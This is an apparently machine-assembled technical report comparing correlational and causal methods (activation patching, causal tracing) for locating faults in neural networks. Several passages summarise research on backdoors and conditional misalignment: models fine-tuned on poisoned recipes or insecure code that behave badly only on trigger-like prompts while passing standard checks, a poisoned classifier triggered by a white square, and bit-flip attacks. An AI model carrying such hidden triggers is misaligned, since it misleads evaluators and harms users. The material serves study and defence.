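# Causal intervention and correlational methods for locating faults in deployed neural networks

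## Faults, components and two kinds of evidence

Fault localisation is the search for the internal part responsible when a neural network's outputs get worse. The networks discussed here are deployed, meaning that people or other programs already use them. Investigators can search in two broad ways. With correlational methods, they record what happens inside the network during good and bad outputs and look for parts that differ between them. With causal methods, they intervene by restoring one part to its state before the decline, letting the rest of the network run as usual, and measuring how much of the lost quality returns. Both methods produce a list of candidate parts, and the two lists may differ.

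Most of the work concerns large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all of these models use a design called the transformer.

### How a transformer computes

A neural network combines numbers that represent an input with stored numbers, called weights, to produce numbers that represent an answer. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they are the same for every input. An activation is a value that some part of the network computes while processing one input, so activations vary from prompt to prompt. A damaged weight stays damaged between runs, but a wrong activation exists only during a run and may be wrong only because an earlier value was wrong.

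A component is any part of the network that an investigator can read or change on its own. The smallest component in common use is the neuron, which is one number in the list that a layer computes. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active both for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars. Researchers therefore also work with learned features, which are combinations of neurons that they hope each correspond to one thing.

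*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer's larger components in order from input to output. An embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A series of blocks then processes these vectors, and a final step turns the result into a score for every possible next token. Each block has an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel and move information between tokens. For example, a head at the word "it" may copy information from the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP then processes each token's vector separately.

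What ties the blocks together is the residual stream, a running sum that each block reads from and adds to. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, write the step that block i performs as

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + ATTNᵢ(hᵢ) + MLPᵢ(hᵢ + ATTNᵢ(hᵢ))

Here hᵢ is the stream as it enters the block, and ATTN and MLP are the outputs of the two layers. The formula leaves out some rescaling. The block adds these outputs to the stream rather than replacing it. As Elhage and colleagues point out, whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

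That property makes faults hard to find. Suppose a weight in block 5 is corrupted. Block 5 then adds a wrong vector to the stream, which becomes part of the input to every later block. Those blocks compute different activations even though their own weights are intact. An investigator who compares the network before and after the fault may see changes in hundreds of places when only one weight is faulty.

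### Four kinds of fault

In this report, a fault is a departure from the intended weights, training result or serving configuration that makes a model's outputs worse. A language model that played chess well last month and plays badly today may have a fault, whereas poor play by a model that was never good at chess is not a fault.

The easiest kind of fault to picture is a stored weight that has changed. Computers hold weights as bits, and failing hardware, cosmic radiation or a deliberate attack can flip a bit without any error message. In attacks that Karamat and colleagues collect from earlier research, 13 flipped bits cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from 69.8% to 0.1%, and three cut that of a compressed version of the language model LLaMA3 8B Instruct from 67.3% to zero. The attackers searched for the most harmful bits to flip. Random flips usually do less damage,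 but not always. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), a paper on defences against such attacks, reports that when about three bits in every ten thousand were flipped at random in OPT-125M, a small language model, the worst trial reached a perplexity of 6,442. This means the model was about as unsure of the next token as if it were guessing among 6,442 equally likely ones. The paper also shows that a single flipped bit can sometimes cause a similar collapse.

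A harmful fine-tune is different, because every bit in memory is as training left it. Fine-tuning means training a finished network further on a smaller set of examples, and the model can learn more from them than the developer intended. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies one such case, called emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code on programming tasks also praises Nazis, lies about facts and gives dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. There may be no single broken spot to find, because fine-tuning can change many weights slightly, and the harm may come from their combined effect.

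A serving error can occur even when the developer's copy of the weights is flawless. An inference engine is the software that loads the model, splits the prompt into tokens, runs the computation and turns the result back into text. To save memory and time, it may store weights at lower precision or cache intermediate results for reuse, and a mistake in either changes what the network computes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, sorted 929 bugs from the public repositories of five engines by symptom. Over 35% of the bugs had symptoms other than a crash. Two of the six symptoms, "unexpected output" and "silent error", matter most for fault localisation because the engine keeps answering and somebody has to notice that the answers are wrong.

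Some faults show only on some inputs. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with 0% for a road trip. A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25.0% when the model was told to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the code examples. After fine-tuning on 10,000 further examples of good behaviour, models could pass the standard questions and still fail on prompts with a hint of code.

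This fourth kind overlaps with the others, since the damage in these experiments is in the weights and a fine-tune put it there. It deserves separate treatment because both methods of localisation compare a clean run, in which the output is correct, with a degraded run, in which it is worse. An investigator who never mentions fish has no degraded run to compare with the clean one.

### Association and intervention

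Here, h is the value of a component and y is the network's output. Two expressions using h and y can look nearly the same but represent quite different knowledge.

The first, p(y | h), is the probability of output y among the runs in which the component happened to have the value h. Anyone who can record activations can estimate it. The second, p(y | do(h)), is the probability of y when the investigator forces the component to the value h and lets the rest of the computation run. The "do" comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) applies his definition to transformers. There, do(Z = z′) replaces the value that Z would have computed from its inputs with z′. Everything that depends on Z is then computed from the new value, while everything before Z stays the same.

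Researchers in medicine or economics often cannot perform the interventions that do(·) denotes, but intervening on a neural network is far easier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats a network and its inputs together as a causal model whose causal graph is the computation graph, so it is already known which part feeds which. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds that such a model has no hidden randomness, so the input and the intervention together determine the output.

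Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. According to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), each rung needs stronger assumptions or data than the one below and gives richer information. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Their running example is a chat model's refusal of harmful requests.

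On the rung of association, a researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refused, and tests whether the activations h at some layer predict the refusals y (whether p(y | h) differs from p(y)). If they do, refusal is decodable from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might produce the same correlation by encoding another concept that drives both the activations and the refusal.

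Intervention means overwriting h with a chosen value h̃ and comparing p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary rate p(y). A difference is evidence that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the layer is the only refusal mechanism, since other routes through the network might have the same effect, and it does not guarantee the same result on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal).

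A counterfactual question is about one particular case. For example, if a model complied with a specific harmful prompt, an investigator can ask what change to its activations would have made it refuse. The answer holds for that pass through the network, and applying it to other prompts requires further assumptions.

People who investigate faults usually want to make a counterfactual claim, on the top rung of the causal ladder, that a wrong answer would have been right if a certain component had been working. Whether they can is disputed. The standard tool is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, and Joshi and colleagues argue that it reaches only the rung of intervention. In their view, patching performs only the second of the three steps a proper counterfactual requires: inferring the background conditions of the observed run, changing the one thing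 in question, and running the model forward with the background held fixed.

This objection looks too strict for an investigator who holds a complete copy of the network. In Asiaee's description the only background condition is the input, which the investigator has. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) carries out all three steps in a known network, though it changes the input, whereas patching overwrites an activation. So for one prompt, with any random choice of tokens held fixed, a patched run shows what that network would have produced. Much of the objection still holds, however. The result is about numbers, not the concept the investigator believes they encode. Once the investigator averages over many prompts, the claim is back on the rung of intervention. And a deployed system can have background conditions that nobody recorded, such as what was in the engine's cache at the time.

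Writers can easily claim more than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the methods allowed. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. They call the review a pilot, but the verbs they single out, such as "encodes" and "mediates", are ones that anyone writing up a fault might naturally use.

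### A network with four components

A network with four components and the input x = 2 illustrates the difference between p(y | h) and p(y | do(h)) and is small enough to work out by hand.

A multiplies the input x by a weight w (a = w·x). The weight should be 1, but in the faulty network it is 0. B doubles A's output (b = 2a), and C triples it (c = 3a). D always outputs 1 (d = 1). The network's output is y = b + d, so c does not affect it.

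| Value | Clean (w = 1) | Faulty (w = 0) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| c | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| y | 5 | 1 | 4 |

A is the fault source. B works correctly and passes the fault's effect on. C is a bystander because the fault changes it but it has no influence on the degraded output. C also changes more than any other component, so an investigator who ranks components by how much they changed will put C first and A below B.

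Now suppose a log contains equal numbers of clean and faulty runs, all with x = 2. Half the runs have the correct output, so p(y = 5) = 1/2. Every run where c was 6 has the correct output, so p(y = 5 | c = 6) = 1 and C is a perfect predictor. But if the investigator forces c to 6 in every run, the faulty runs still output y = 1 because nothing uses c, so p(y = 5 | do(c = 6)) remains 1/2. For B the two quantities agree, since p(y = 5 | b = 4) and p(y = 5 | do(b = 4)) are both 1.

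D is the opposite of C. Its value never changes, so it has no association with good or bad outputs, but it still affects the output. Setting d to 0 makes even the clean network output 4. A search for components whose values changed can therefore miss a component that the output depends on.

The example is easier than real cases in at least one respect. In a transformer, C would add its output to the residual stream, where later blocks could use it, so a real bystander is more likely to have a very small effect than none.

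### Four questions

"What went wrong in the network?" bundles together several questions that call for different evidence.

It is not always clear whether a network has a fault. The small network does, because it outputs 1 where it should output 5. In a deployed system, quality can fall because users have started to send harder prompts, even though the weights and software have not changed. Conversely, the model in the fish recipe example is damaged but shows no problems on the usual tests.

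Comparing the network with a clean reference is enough to show which parts changed. The reference can be a trusted copy of the network or a record of its activations, but it must date from before the fault. In the example, the parts that changed are A, B and C. This finding is on the rung of association, and it is sound as long as nobody treats it as more than an association.

Finding which parts carry the damage to the output requires an intervention. Forcing c to 6 in the faulty network leaves y at 1, while forcing b to 4 restores y to 5, so B carries the damage and C does not. A also carries it, since B gets its value from A.

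A component can carry damage that began elsewhere. B passed the test for carrying damage, but it still doubles its input as it should, and replacing it with a fresh copy would produce the same wrong output, because the fault is in w. In a real network, the fault might be one flipped bit, or a fine-tune whose effects are spread over millions of weights. With a serving error, it might be a line of code in the inference engine, in which case every component that carries the damage is, like B, working correctly.

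## What signals that change with degraded output can establish

A correlational signal is a measured difference in a component's behaviour between good and bad runs. Researchers can compute one in several ways, the oldest of which comes from debugging ordinary software.

### Scores borrowed from software debugging

To find a bug, a programmer can run a program on many tests and record which blocks of code each test executes. A block that runs in most of the failing tests and few of the passing ones is worth inspecting. This method is called spectrum-based fault localisation, where the "spectrum" is the record of which blocks ran. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) applies it to predicting failures in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements.

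A neural network usually has no blocks that some inputs skip, since every neuron computes a value every time. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, who describe their work as the first to apply fault localisation to such networks, got round this with a threshold. They counted a neuron as active in a run if its value exceeded the threshold. Each neuron then has four counts: the failing and passing runs in which it was active (a_f and a_s), and the failing and passing runs in which it was not (n_f and n_s). With F failing runs and S passing runs in total, the three scores they used are

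Tarantula = (a_f / F) / (a_f / F + a_s / S)

Ochiai = a_f / √(F · (a_f + a_s))

D* = (a_f)³ / (a_s + n_f)

Tarantula compares the rate at which a component is active in failing runs with the rate in passing runs. Its score is 1 for a component that is active only in failing runs, and 0.5 for one that is active at the same rate in both. Ochiai's score also falls when the component is inactive in many of the failing runs. D* (read "D-star") raises a_f, the number of failing runs in which the component was active, to an adjustable power. It then divides the result by the number of runs that do not fit the suspicion, which are passing runs with the component active and failing runs with it inactive. Eniser and colleagues set the exponent to 3.

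Suppose an investigator has 100 failing and 100 passing runs, and two components, P and Q, stand out.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Active in failing runs | 90 | 60 |
| Active in passing runs | 30 | 5 |
| Tarantula | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Ochiai | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| D* | 18,225 | 4,800 |

Tarantula ranks Q as the main suspect, while Ochiai and D* rank P first. Q's Tarantula score is high mainly because Q is almost never active in good runs. But Q is also inactive in 40 of the failures, which lowers its score more under Ochiai than under Tarantula.

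Logging more ordinary traffic can change the ranking even when the network stays the same. Failures in a deployed system are usually rare, so suppose the log holds 10,000 passing runs instead of 100, with P and Q active at the same rates as before (in 3,000 and 500 of them). The Tarantula scores do not change. The Ochiai scores drop to 0.16 for P and 0.25 for Q, so Ochiai now ranks Q first, as does D*.

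No formula applied to these counts can establish whether P or Q causes the failures, because the counts are compatible with either, both or neither being the cause. Such formulas also disagree in practice. In one of the image classifiers that Eniser and colleagues studied, D* placed most of the suspicious neurons in the early hidden layers, while Tarantula did not.

### Activation patterns, drift and probes

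Looking at one neuron at a time discards information about combinations of neurons. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the pattern of activations across a layer. For each class that an image classifier can output, it learns from correctly classified inputs which neurons in the layer are typically on and which are off. When the classifier mislabels an input, the method compares the layer's activations with the pattern for the correct class and flags the neurons that don't match.

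A neuron's state depends on the connections that feed it, so they also score each incoming connection. If Nᵢ(X) is the value at the start of connection i for input X and wᵢ is the weight, the score is

score(i) = mean of |Nᵢ(X) · wᵢ| over failing runs − mean of |Nᵢ(X) · wᵢ| over passing runs

Usman and colleagues give the example of a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. When the network correctly puts an input in class 0, the second hidden layer has the pattern (off, on). The input (1.5, 2.0) should also be in class 0, but the network puts it in class 1, and the pattern is (on, on). They therefore suspect the first neuron of that layer. Its two incoming connections score 2.0 and 2.81. They change the weight of the higher-scoring connection from −1.5 to −1.9. This switches the neuron off, and the network then puts the input in class 0.

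The weight of −1.5 was not necessarily the fault, because changing the weight on the lower-scoring connection from 2.0 to 1.6 also corrects the failing input and leaves the four passing inputs in their correct classes. The scores also depend partly on the size of the numbers in the failing input. Halving both numbers lowers the scores from 2.0 and 2.81 to −0.5 and 0.75, but leaves the decision unchanged because the example network adds no constants to its sums.

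More recent scores combine several measurements. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) scores weights in the MLP layers of a vision transformer, a transformer that classifies images. For each neuron, it measures how much the neuron's variability, including how it varies together with other neurons, differs between correctly classified and misclassified images. It multiplies this difference by the neuron's average activation on the misclassified images, so a neuron scores highly only if both are large. It then combines this neuron score with two older measurements for each weight: how strongly the weight influences the output, and how steeply the error changes when the weight changes slightly. The second is a gradient, which estimates the effect of a very small intervention, so the combined score is not purely correlational.

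Drift is a simpler idea. It is the distance between a component's activations now and its activations in some baseline. An investigator with a clean reference can give both copies the same prompt, as Karamat and colleagues do, and compare them block by block with cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as the directions diverge. In one experiment, it dropped sharply at block 9 of a language model after a bit flip in that block. Finding where two runs first diverge is a separate task, but even the size of the drift needs careful interpretation, because cosine similarity ignores length. A fault that doubled every number a layer outputs would leave that layer's similarity at 1.

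Without a clean copy of the network, the investigator may have only records, such as each component's average activation last month. A common measure is then the change in that average divided by the component's usual spread. On live traffic, this measure mixes changes in the network with changes in what users ask. Replaying a fixed set of prompts avoids this problem. If activations on those prompts still change by more than rounding error, the weights or the serving system has changed.

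A probe is a small model that an investigator trains to predict something from another model's activations. To predict failure, the usual choice is logistic regression:

p(failure | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·h + k))

Here h is the list of activations at some layer, and the investigator fits the numbers v and k to runs with known outcomes. A probe can detect a signal spread over hundreds of neurons, none of which has a high suspiciousness score. It can also give a warning before the model finishes its answer. But with 200 runs and 768 activations per run, a linear probe can almost always separate "failing" from "passing" perfectly, even if the labels are random. Its accuracy therefore counts as evidence only when measured on runs it was not fitted to.

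A probe that accurately predicts failures on new runs does not show that the layer causes them, just as decoding refusal from a layer does not show that the layer computes refusal. The probe might instead be detecting how difficult the question is. A second probe, trained on simple features of the prompt such as its length and topic, can help check this. If it predicts failure equally well, the activations add little predictive information.

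### How researchers tested the suspects

DeepFault deserves attention because later researchers built on it and because its test is easy to over-interpret. Eniser and colleagues used six small image classifiers. Three classified handwritten digits from MNIST and had between 18,680 and 27,420 trainable parameters each. The other three sorted small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes and had between about 411,000 and 1.25 million. All six were trained normally, and nobody had planted or identified a fault in any of them. Eniser and colleagues used "suspicious neuron" to mean one whose weights were poorly adjusted after training.

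After ranking the neurons, they took images that the network classified correctly and altered the pixels slightly to raise the activations of the top-ranked neurons. No pixel could change by more than 10% of its range. If the network then misclassified the images, they counted this as evidence for the ranking. For comparison, they made similar alterations to raise the activations of randomly chosen neurons.

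| Network, ten neurons raised | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MNIST network | 23% | 20% | 23% | 75% |
| First CIFAR-10 network | 20% | 16% | 90% | 79% |

The figures are the shares of altered images that the network still classified correctly, so a lower figure means that raising the chosen neurons' activation caused more misclassifications. Tarantula and Ochiai beat random choice on all six networks, while D* did so only on the MNIST networks.

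A neuron could pass the DeepFault test with nothing wrong with its weights, so the test does not establish Eniser and colleagues' conclusion that the neurons they found were insufficiently trained. For example, a healthy neuron might respond to the closed loop at the top of a 9. It will probably be active when the network mistakes a 4 for a 9, so it gets a high score. Raising its activation on a correctly classified 4 will probably make the network answer 9, and the neuron would then pass the test. The test does show that the ranked neurons influence the answer more than random neurons with a similar spread across the layers.

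Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, object that DeepFault treats neurons as if they acted alone, although a problem in one neuron affects the whole pathway through it. They rank pathways instead and report a fault detection rate of 96.75%, against 89.90% for DeepFault. But they too generate inputs that activate the suspect pathways, so the improvement is open to the same doubt. They also point out that no classifier is right every time, so a misclassification need not mean there is a bug. This caveat applies to all such scores.

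A repair experiment can show that a score finds weights worth changing, but not, on its own, that those weights were at fault. Ishimoto and colleagues select the 472 highest-scoring weights in the last block's MLP and then search for new values that correct a chosen type of error. On images not used for the repair, this corrected 74.7% of the targeted errors on average, compared with 8.3% for 472 randomly chosen weights. Ishimoto and colleagues suggest that the score tends to select weights with a strong influence on the output, which would also explain why the repair broke 1.5% of previously correct answers, compared with 0.2% for the random weights. Nobody knew which weights were at fault in these networks, if any were, so the selected weights could not be checked against the faulty ones.

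The same caution applies when researchers know the cause. Usman and colleagues trained a digit classifier on poisoned data, so that a white square in the corner of an image made it answer 7. Repairing the last layer raised its accuracy on images with the square from 10.38% to 55.94%, while repairing an earlier layer added only 1.81 percentage points. Most of the damage could have been in the last layer, but it could equally be that changes to the last layer can override damage from anywhere in the network, since every answer passes through it.

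Most evaluations with known faults concern a different kind of fault. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, tested four tools on faults such as a wrong learning rate or loss function. These are mistakes in setting up the network or its training, and several of the tools look for them in measurements taken during training. When only the official fix counted as correct, the best average recall (the share of real faults that a tool found) was 0.31, and the best average precision (the share of its reports that were correct) was 0.23. Humbatova and colleagues then searched for other changes that improved each network at least as much as the official fix, training each candidate ten times to account for random variation. When they counted these changes as correct too, the best tool, DeepFD, reached a recall of 0.61 and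 a precision of 0.41. A faulty network can have several good fixes, so its fault may not be unique even if someone planted it deliberately.

In a follow-up, *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to name the likely faults in each program, and it reached an average recall of 0.91. Reading the code can apparently work better than watching the network train for this kind of fault, but it would not help with a flipped bit, which leaves no trace in the code.

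In *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) study the faults closest to those of interest here. They fine-tuned seven transformers on nine tasks, with and without injected faults, and collected 5,556 labelled examples. Each faulty run contained only one injected fault, such as scaled MLP weights, a broken attention mask or a stale cache. A system trained on measurements from every component told faulty runs from clean ones with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.826 to 0.909 on pairs of models and tasks it had not seen. In a separate trial with 21 developers, the share of correct repair decisions rose from 57.1% to 83.3% when they had the system's diagnosis.

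These results suggest that correlational signals become much more useful when there is already a record of what many known faults look like, because the system can match a new pattern to an old one. But the models had at most 125 million parameters, far fewer than today's large language models, and matching is little help with a kind of fault that is missing from the collection. The F1 score also measures whether the system noticed a fault, not whether it named the right component. Jahan and colleagues stress that visible symptoms rarely identify the component. Poor results after fine-tuning, for example, can come from a faulty attention mask, old cache entries or wrong information about token positions.

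### From "changed with the output" to "caused the degradation"

Suppose an investigator finds a component that behaves differently in the degraded runs and concludes that it caused the degradation. Written out in full, the argument is longer than it looks:

1. The component behaves differently in degraded runs and clean runs.
2. The difference is not a coincidence.
3. No other difference between the two sets of runs produced both the component's change and the worse output.
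4. The component changed before the output went wrong and not because of it.
5. The output would have been better if the component had kept its clean value.

Therefore, the component's change caused at least some of the degradation.

A correlational signal supports the claim that the component behaves differently when output is degraded, and with enough runs it can rule out coincidence. The remaining premises need other support. The conclusion depends mostly on the last premise, which is a claim about p(y | do(h)), and a log of activations records only what happened without intervention.

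**Chance** is the explanation that statistics handles best. The vision transformer in Ishimoto and colleagues' experiments has 12 blocks with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total. If none of them had any connection with failure, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still flag about 1,840. Small samples make this worse. One of their error sets gave the repair only 14 images to work with. If every neuron were active at random in half of all images, about two of the 36,864 would be active in all 14 by chance. Ishimoto and colleagues searched only the last block, which reduces the problem. Stricter thresholds and a second set of runs deal with it. The differences for P and Q, 90 against 30 and 60 against 5, are far too large to be due to chance, even among so many neurons.

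**A common upstream cause** is harder to exclude, because more data only confirms the correlation. In the four-component network, A's faulty weight causes both C's change and the wrong output, and C ranks first by size of change only because it triples its input. Dividing each change by the clean value corrects for the tripling, and A, B and C then tie at 100%. The tie still does not distinguish A, the source of the fault, from C, which does not cause the wrong output.

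A wrong output can also change the activity of a component that didn't cause it. A language model reads the tokens it has already written, so a wrong token affects its later activations. Q might be a healthy component that is active when a text contradicts itself, which would make it active in many failing runs and few passing ones, as in the table. Recording activations only up to the first wrong token would rule out this explanation.

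A signal that changes when output degrades may also be unable to affect that output. Jahan and colleagues describe a real bug in Diffusers, a software library for image generation. To run faster, the library merged three sets of attention weights into one but left the originals in place. Fine-tuning then updated parameters attached to the originals, while the model computed its outputs from the merged copy. Comparing parameters before and after fine-tuning would have shown many changes, none of which affected the output.

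A shift in inputs could explain P. Suppose P is active whenever a prompt contains computer code, and the model fails more often on code.

| | Failing runs | Passing runs | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with code | 90 | 30 | always active |
| Other prompts | 10 | 70 | never active |

These are the same 90 and 30 as before. Within each type of prompt, P is equally active in failing and passing runs, so its association with failure disappears. This doesn't rule P out as a cause, because P could be the step through which code prompts lead to failures. P is active for every code prompt, so the log contains no run that shows what would happen to those prompts without it.

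**Compensation by a healthy component** is the most awkward case, because the signal implicates a component that is reducing the error. Suppose the small network has a fifth component, E, whose output e is 2 when b is below 1 and 0 otherwise, and the network adds e to its final output. In the clean network b is 4, so e is 0 and y is still 5. In the faulty network b is 0, so e is 2 and y is 3 instead of 1. E is active in all the failing runs and none of the passing ones, so its Tarantula score is 1, the maximum. Yet switching E off would make the output worse, returning y to 1.

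### Causes that leave no correlation

A low score does not rule out a fault in a component either. Suppose that, in the original four-component network, w is intact but D is broken and outputs 0 instead of 1. The network then computes 2x instead of 2x + 1. If users accept any answer within 10% of the right one, the run with x = 2 fails because the output is 4 instead of 5. With x = 10, the output is 20 instead of 21, which users accept.

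In a log of this network's runs, d is always 0, so it has no correlation with failure even though it is the source of the fault. A, B and C are healthy, but their values are lower in the failing runs because the failures happen on small inputs. Comparing good and bad runs of the same network therefore points to A, B and C and misses d. Comparing the network with a clean reference on the same input would reveal the fault, because only d would differ.

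The suspiciousness scores also miss faults that silence a component, because they are high only for components that are active in failing runs. Suppose the original fault (w = 0) is present in 100 of 200 runs, x = 2 throughout, and a component counts as active when its value is above zero. A, B and C are active in every passing run and no failing run, so a_f is 0 and their Tarantula, Ochiai and D* scores are all 0. D is active in all 200 runs and scores 0.5 on Tarantula and 0.71 on Ochiai. D therefore ranks first, although it is the only component the fault did not affect, and the fault source ties for last. An investigator who thinks to count inactivity instead will find A, B and C at the top.

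Causes can also go undetected when they involve a combination of components. Suppose that components G and H are each on half the time, independently of each other, and that the output is wrong whenever one is on and the other off. G is on in half the failing runs and half the passing runs, and so is H. Each therefore has a Tarantula score of 0.5, the same as a component with no connection to failure, yet setting G to match H would prevent every failure. Vares and Johnson (2025), in *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, argue that wrong predictions generally arise from several factors together, including interactions among neurons, rather than from one faulty part. To the extent that they are right, any method that scores components one by one will miss some of the causes. They also note that researchers have no standard benchmark for causal repair, so it is hard to say how often their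 claim holds.

### Using the signals

If activations on a fixed set of prompts no longer match last month's record, something in the network or its serving system has changed, regardless of what users have been asking. Replaying the prompts every day also shows which day the change happened. If a software update was installed that day and the stored weights are the same as the day before, the update is a much more likely cause than any neuron.

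Splitting the runs by prompt type shows which inputs are associated with the failures. In the example with code prompts, this is arguably the most useful information in the log. The investigator can use it to find degraded runs for the next round of tests, even though it doesn't establish P's role.

Investigators can use the rankings to decide which of those tests to run first. Intervening on each of 36,864 neurons in 100 failing runs would take nearly 3.7 million runs, while a shortlist of 50 would take 5,000. In the four-component network, A ranks below B and C, so a sensible shortlist includes components upstream of the highest-scoring ones, even if they changed less. It also includes components that seem unchanged but that the output depends on heavily.

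Testing P and Q would mean setting each in turn to its usual state in passing runs, leaving the rest of the network alone, and checking whether the failing outputs improve. None of the 200 runs in the log included such a test.

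## Restoring a clean activation and measuring the recovered output

In activation restoration, the investigator copies a component's clean activation into a degraded run and measures how much the output improves, which is the test that the log for P and Q could not provide. Researchers use the term "denoising" for activation patching in this direction, from clean to degraded.

### The procedure

Suppose a model answered a certain prompt correctly last month and answers it wrongly today, and the investigator holds a copy from each date. The test then has six steps:

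1. Run the clean copy on the prompt and store the activations of the components under suspicion.
2. Run the faulty copy on the same prompt and measure the quality of its output.
3. Run the faulty copy again, and when the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the stored clean one.
4. Let every later component compute as usual from the new value. Earlier components keep their degraded values.
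5. Measure the output on the same scale as before.
6. Go back to step 3 for the next component, restoring one at a time.

The faulty weights stay in place throughout. The overwritten activation lasts for one run, so this is a test and not a repair. (Putting clean weights back is a different intervention, with different results.)

The recovery score expresses the improvement as a share of the quality that the fault took away:

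recovery score = (restored − degraded) / (clean − degraded)

The recovery score is 1 if the output returns to its clean quality and 0 if it does not improve. If the clean and degraded outputs are equally good, there is no loss to recover, so the score is undefined.

In the four-component network, with x = 2, the clean output is 5 and the degraded output is 1, so the denominator is always 4.

| Restored | a | b | c | d | y | Recovery score |
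|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

C changed more than any other component, but it scores 0 here. D also scores 0, because its clean and faulty values are the same, so restoring it does nothing even though the output depends on it. A and B score the same because restoring either one returns y to 5. Restoring A also corrects b, while restoring B bypasses the faulty weight and leaves a at 0. The score therefore cannot distinguish the source of the fault from a healthy component that passes on its effect.

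Scores can also be negative. In the version with the compensating component E, restoring E to its clean value of 0 lowers y from 3 to 1, so E's score is (1 − 3) / (5 − 3) = −1.

Restoring activations one at a time takes many runs in a real network. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 144 attention heads, so testing each head on one prompt takes 146 runs, including the clean and degraded ones. Gradients can estimate the same effects with less computation.

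In long answers, the two copies may write different tokens. After that, the activations at a given position belong to different texts, and copying one over the other makes little sense. The investigator can avoid this by giving both copies the same text up to the point where their answers first differ, then measuring the prediction of the next token.

A dummy restoration is also a useful check. The investigator copies a component's degraded activation back into the degraded run, and the output should not change. If it does, the copying code has a mistake or the run is not repeatable.

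### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used this procedure, which they called causal tracing, to investigate where a language model recalls facts. They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

GPT-2 XL was not faulty, so "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" created a degraded run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, such as "The Space Needle". The noise had a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings. With the noise still in place, the paper restored the residual stream at one token and one layer to its value from the clean run, let the model finish, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. It repeated this across tokens and layers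 for 1,000 facts the model already knew, with ten noise samples for each fact.

The noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, a loss that Meng and colleagues give as 18.6 percentage points. They reported the gain from each restoration in percentage points too, and dividing it by 18.6 gives the recovery score. The largest effects at the last token of the subject's name were:

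| Restored | Average gain (points) | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at layer 15 of 48 | 8.7 | 0.47 |
| MLP outputs in ten neighbouring layers | 6.6 | 0.35 |
| Attention outputs in ten neighbouring layers | 1.6 | 0.09 |

The appendix gives a lower figure for the residual stream, which would put its score at about 0.35.

A high score near the end of the network was expected, because the model computes its output from the residual stream at the last token after the last layer, so restoring that vector always recovers the clean output. Meng and colleagues were interested in the early peak, which appeared in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, well before the model produces its output.

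They then tested whether the MLPs at that token were responsible for the effect. They restored a state as before but held the MLP outputs at that token at their degraded values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs instead did not produce this pattern. A clean state in a low layer therefore helps largely because later MLPs process it. The equivalent test in the small network is to restore *a* while holding *b* at 0. The output stays at 1, which shows that A affects it only through B.

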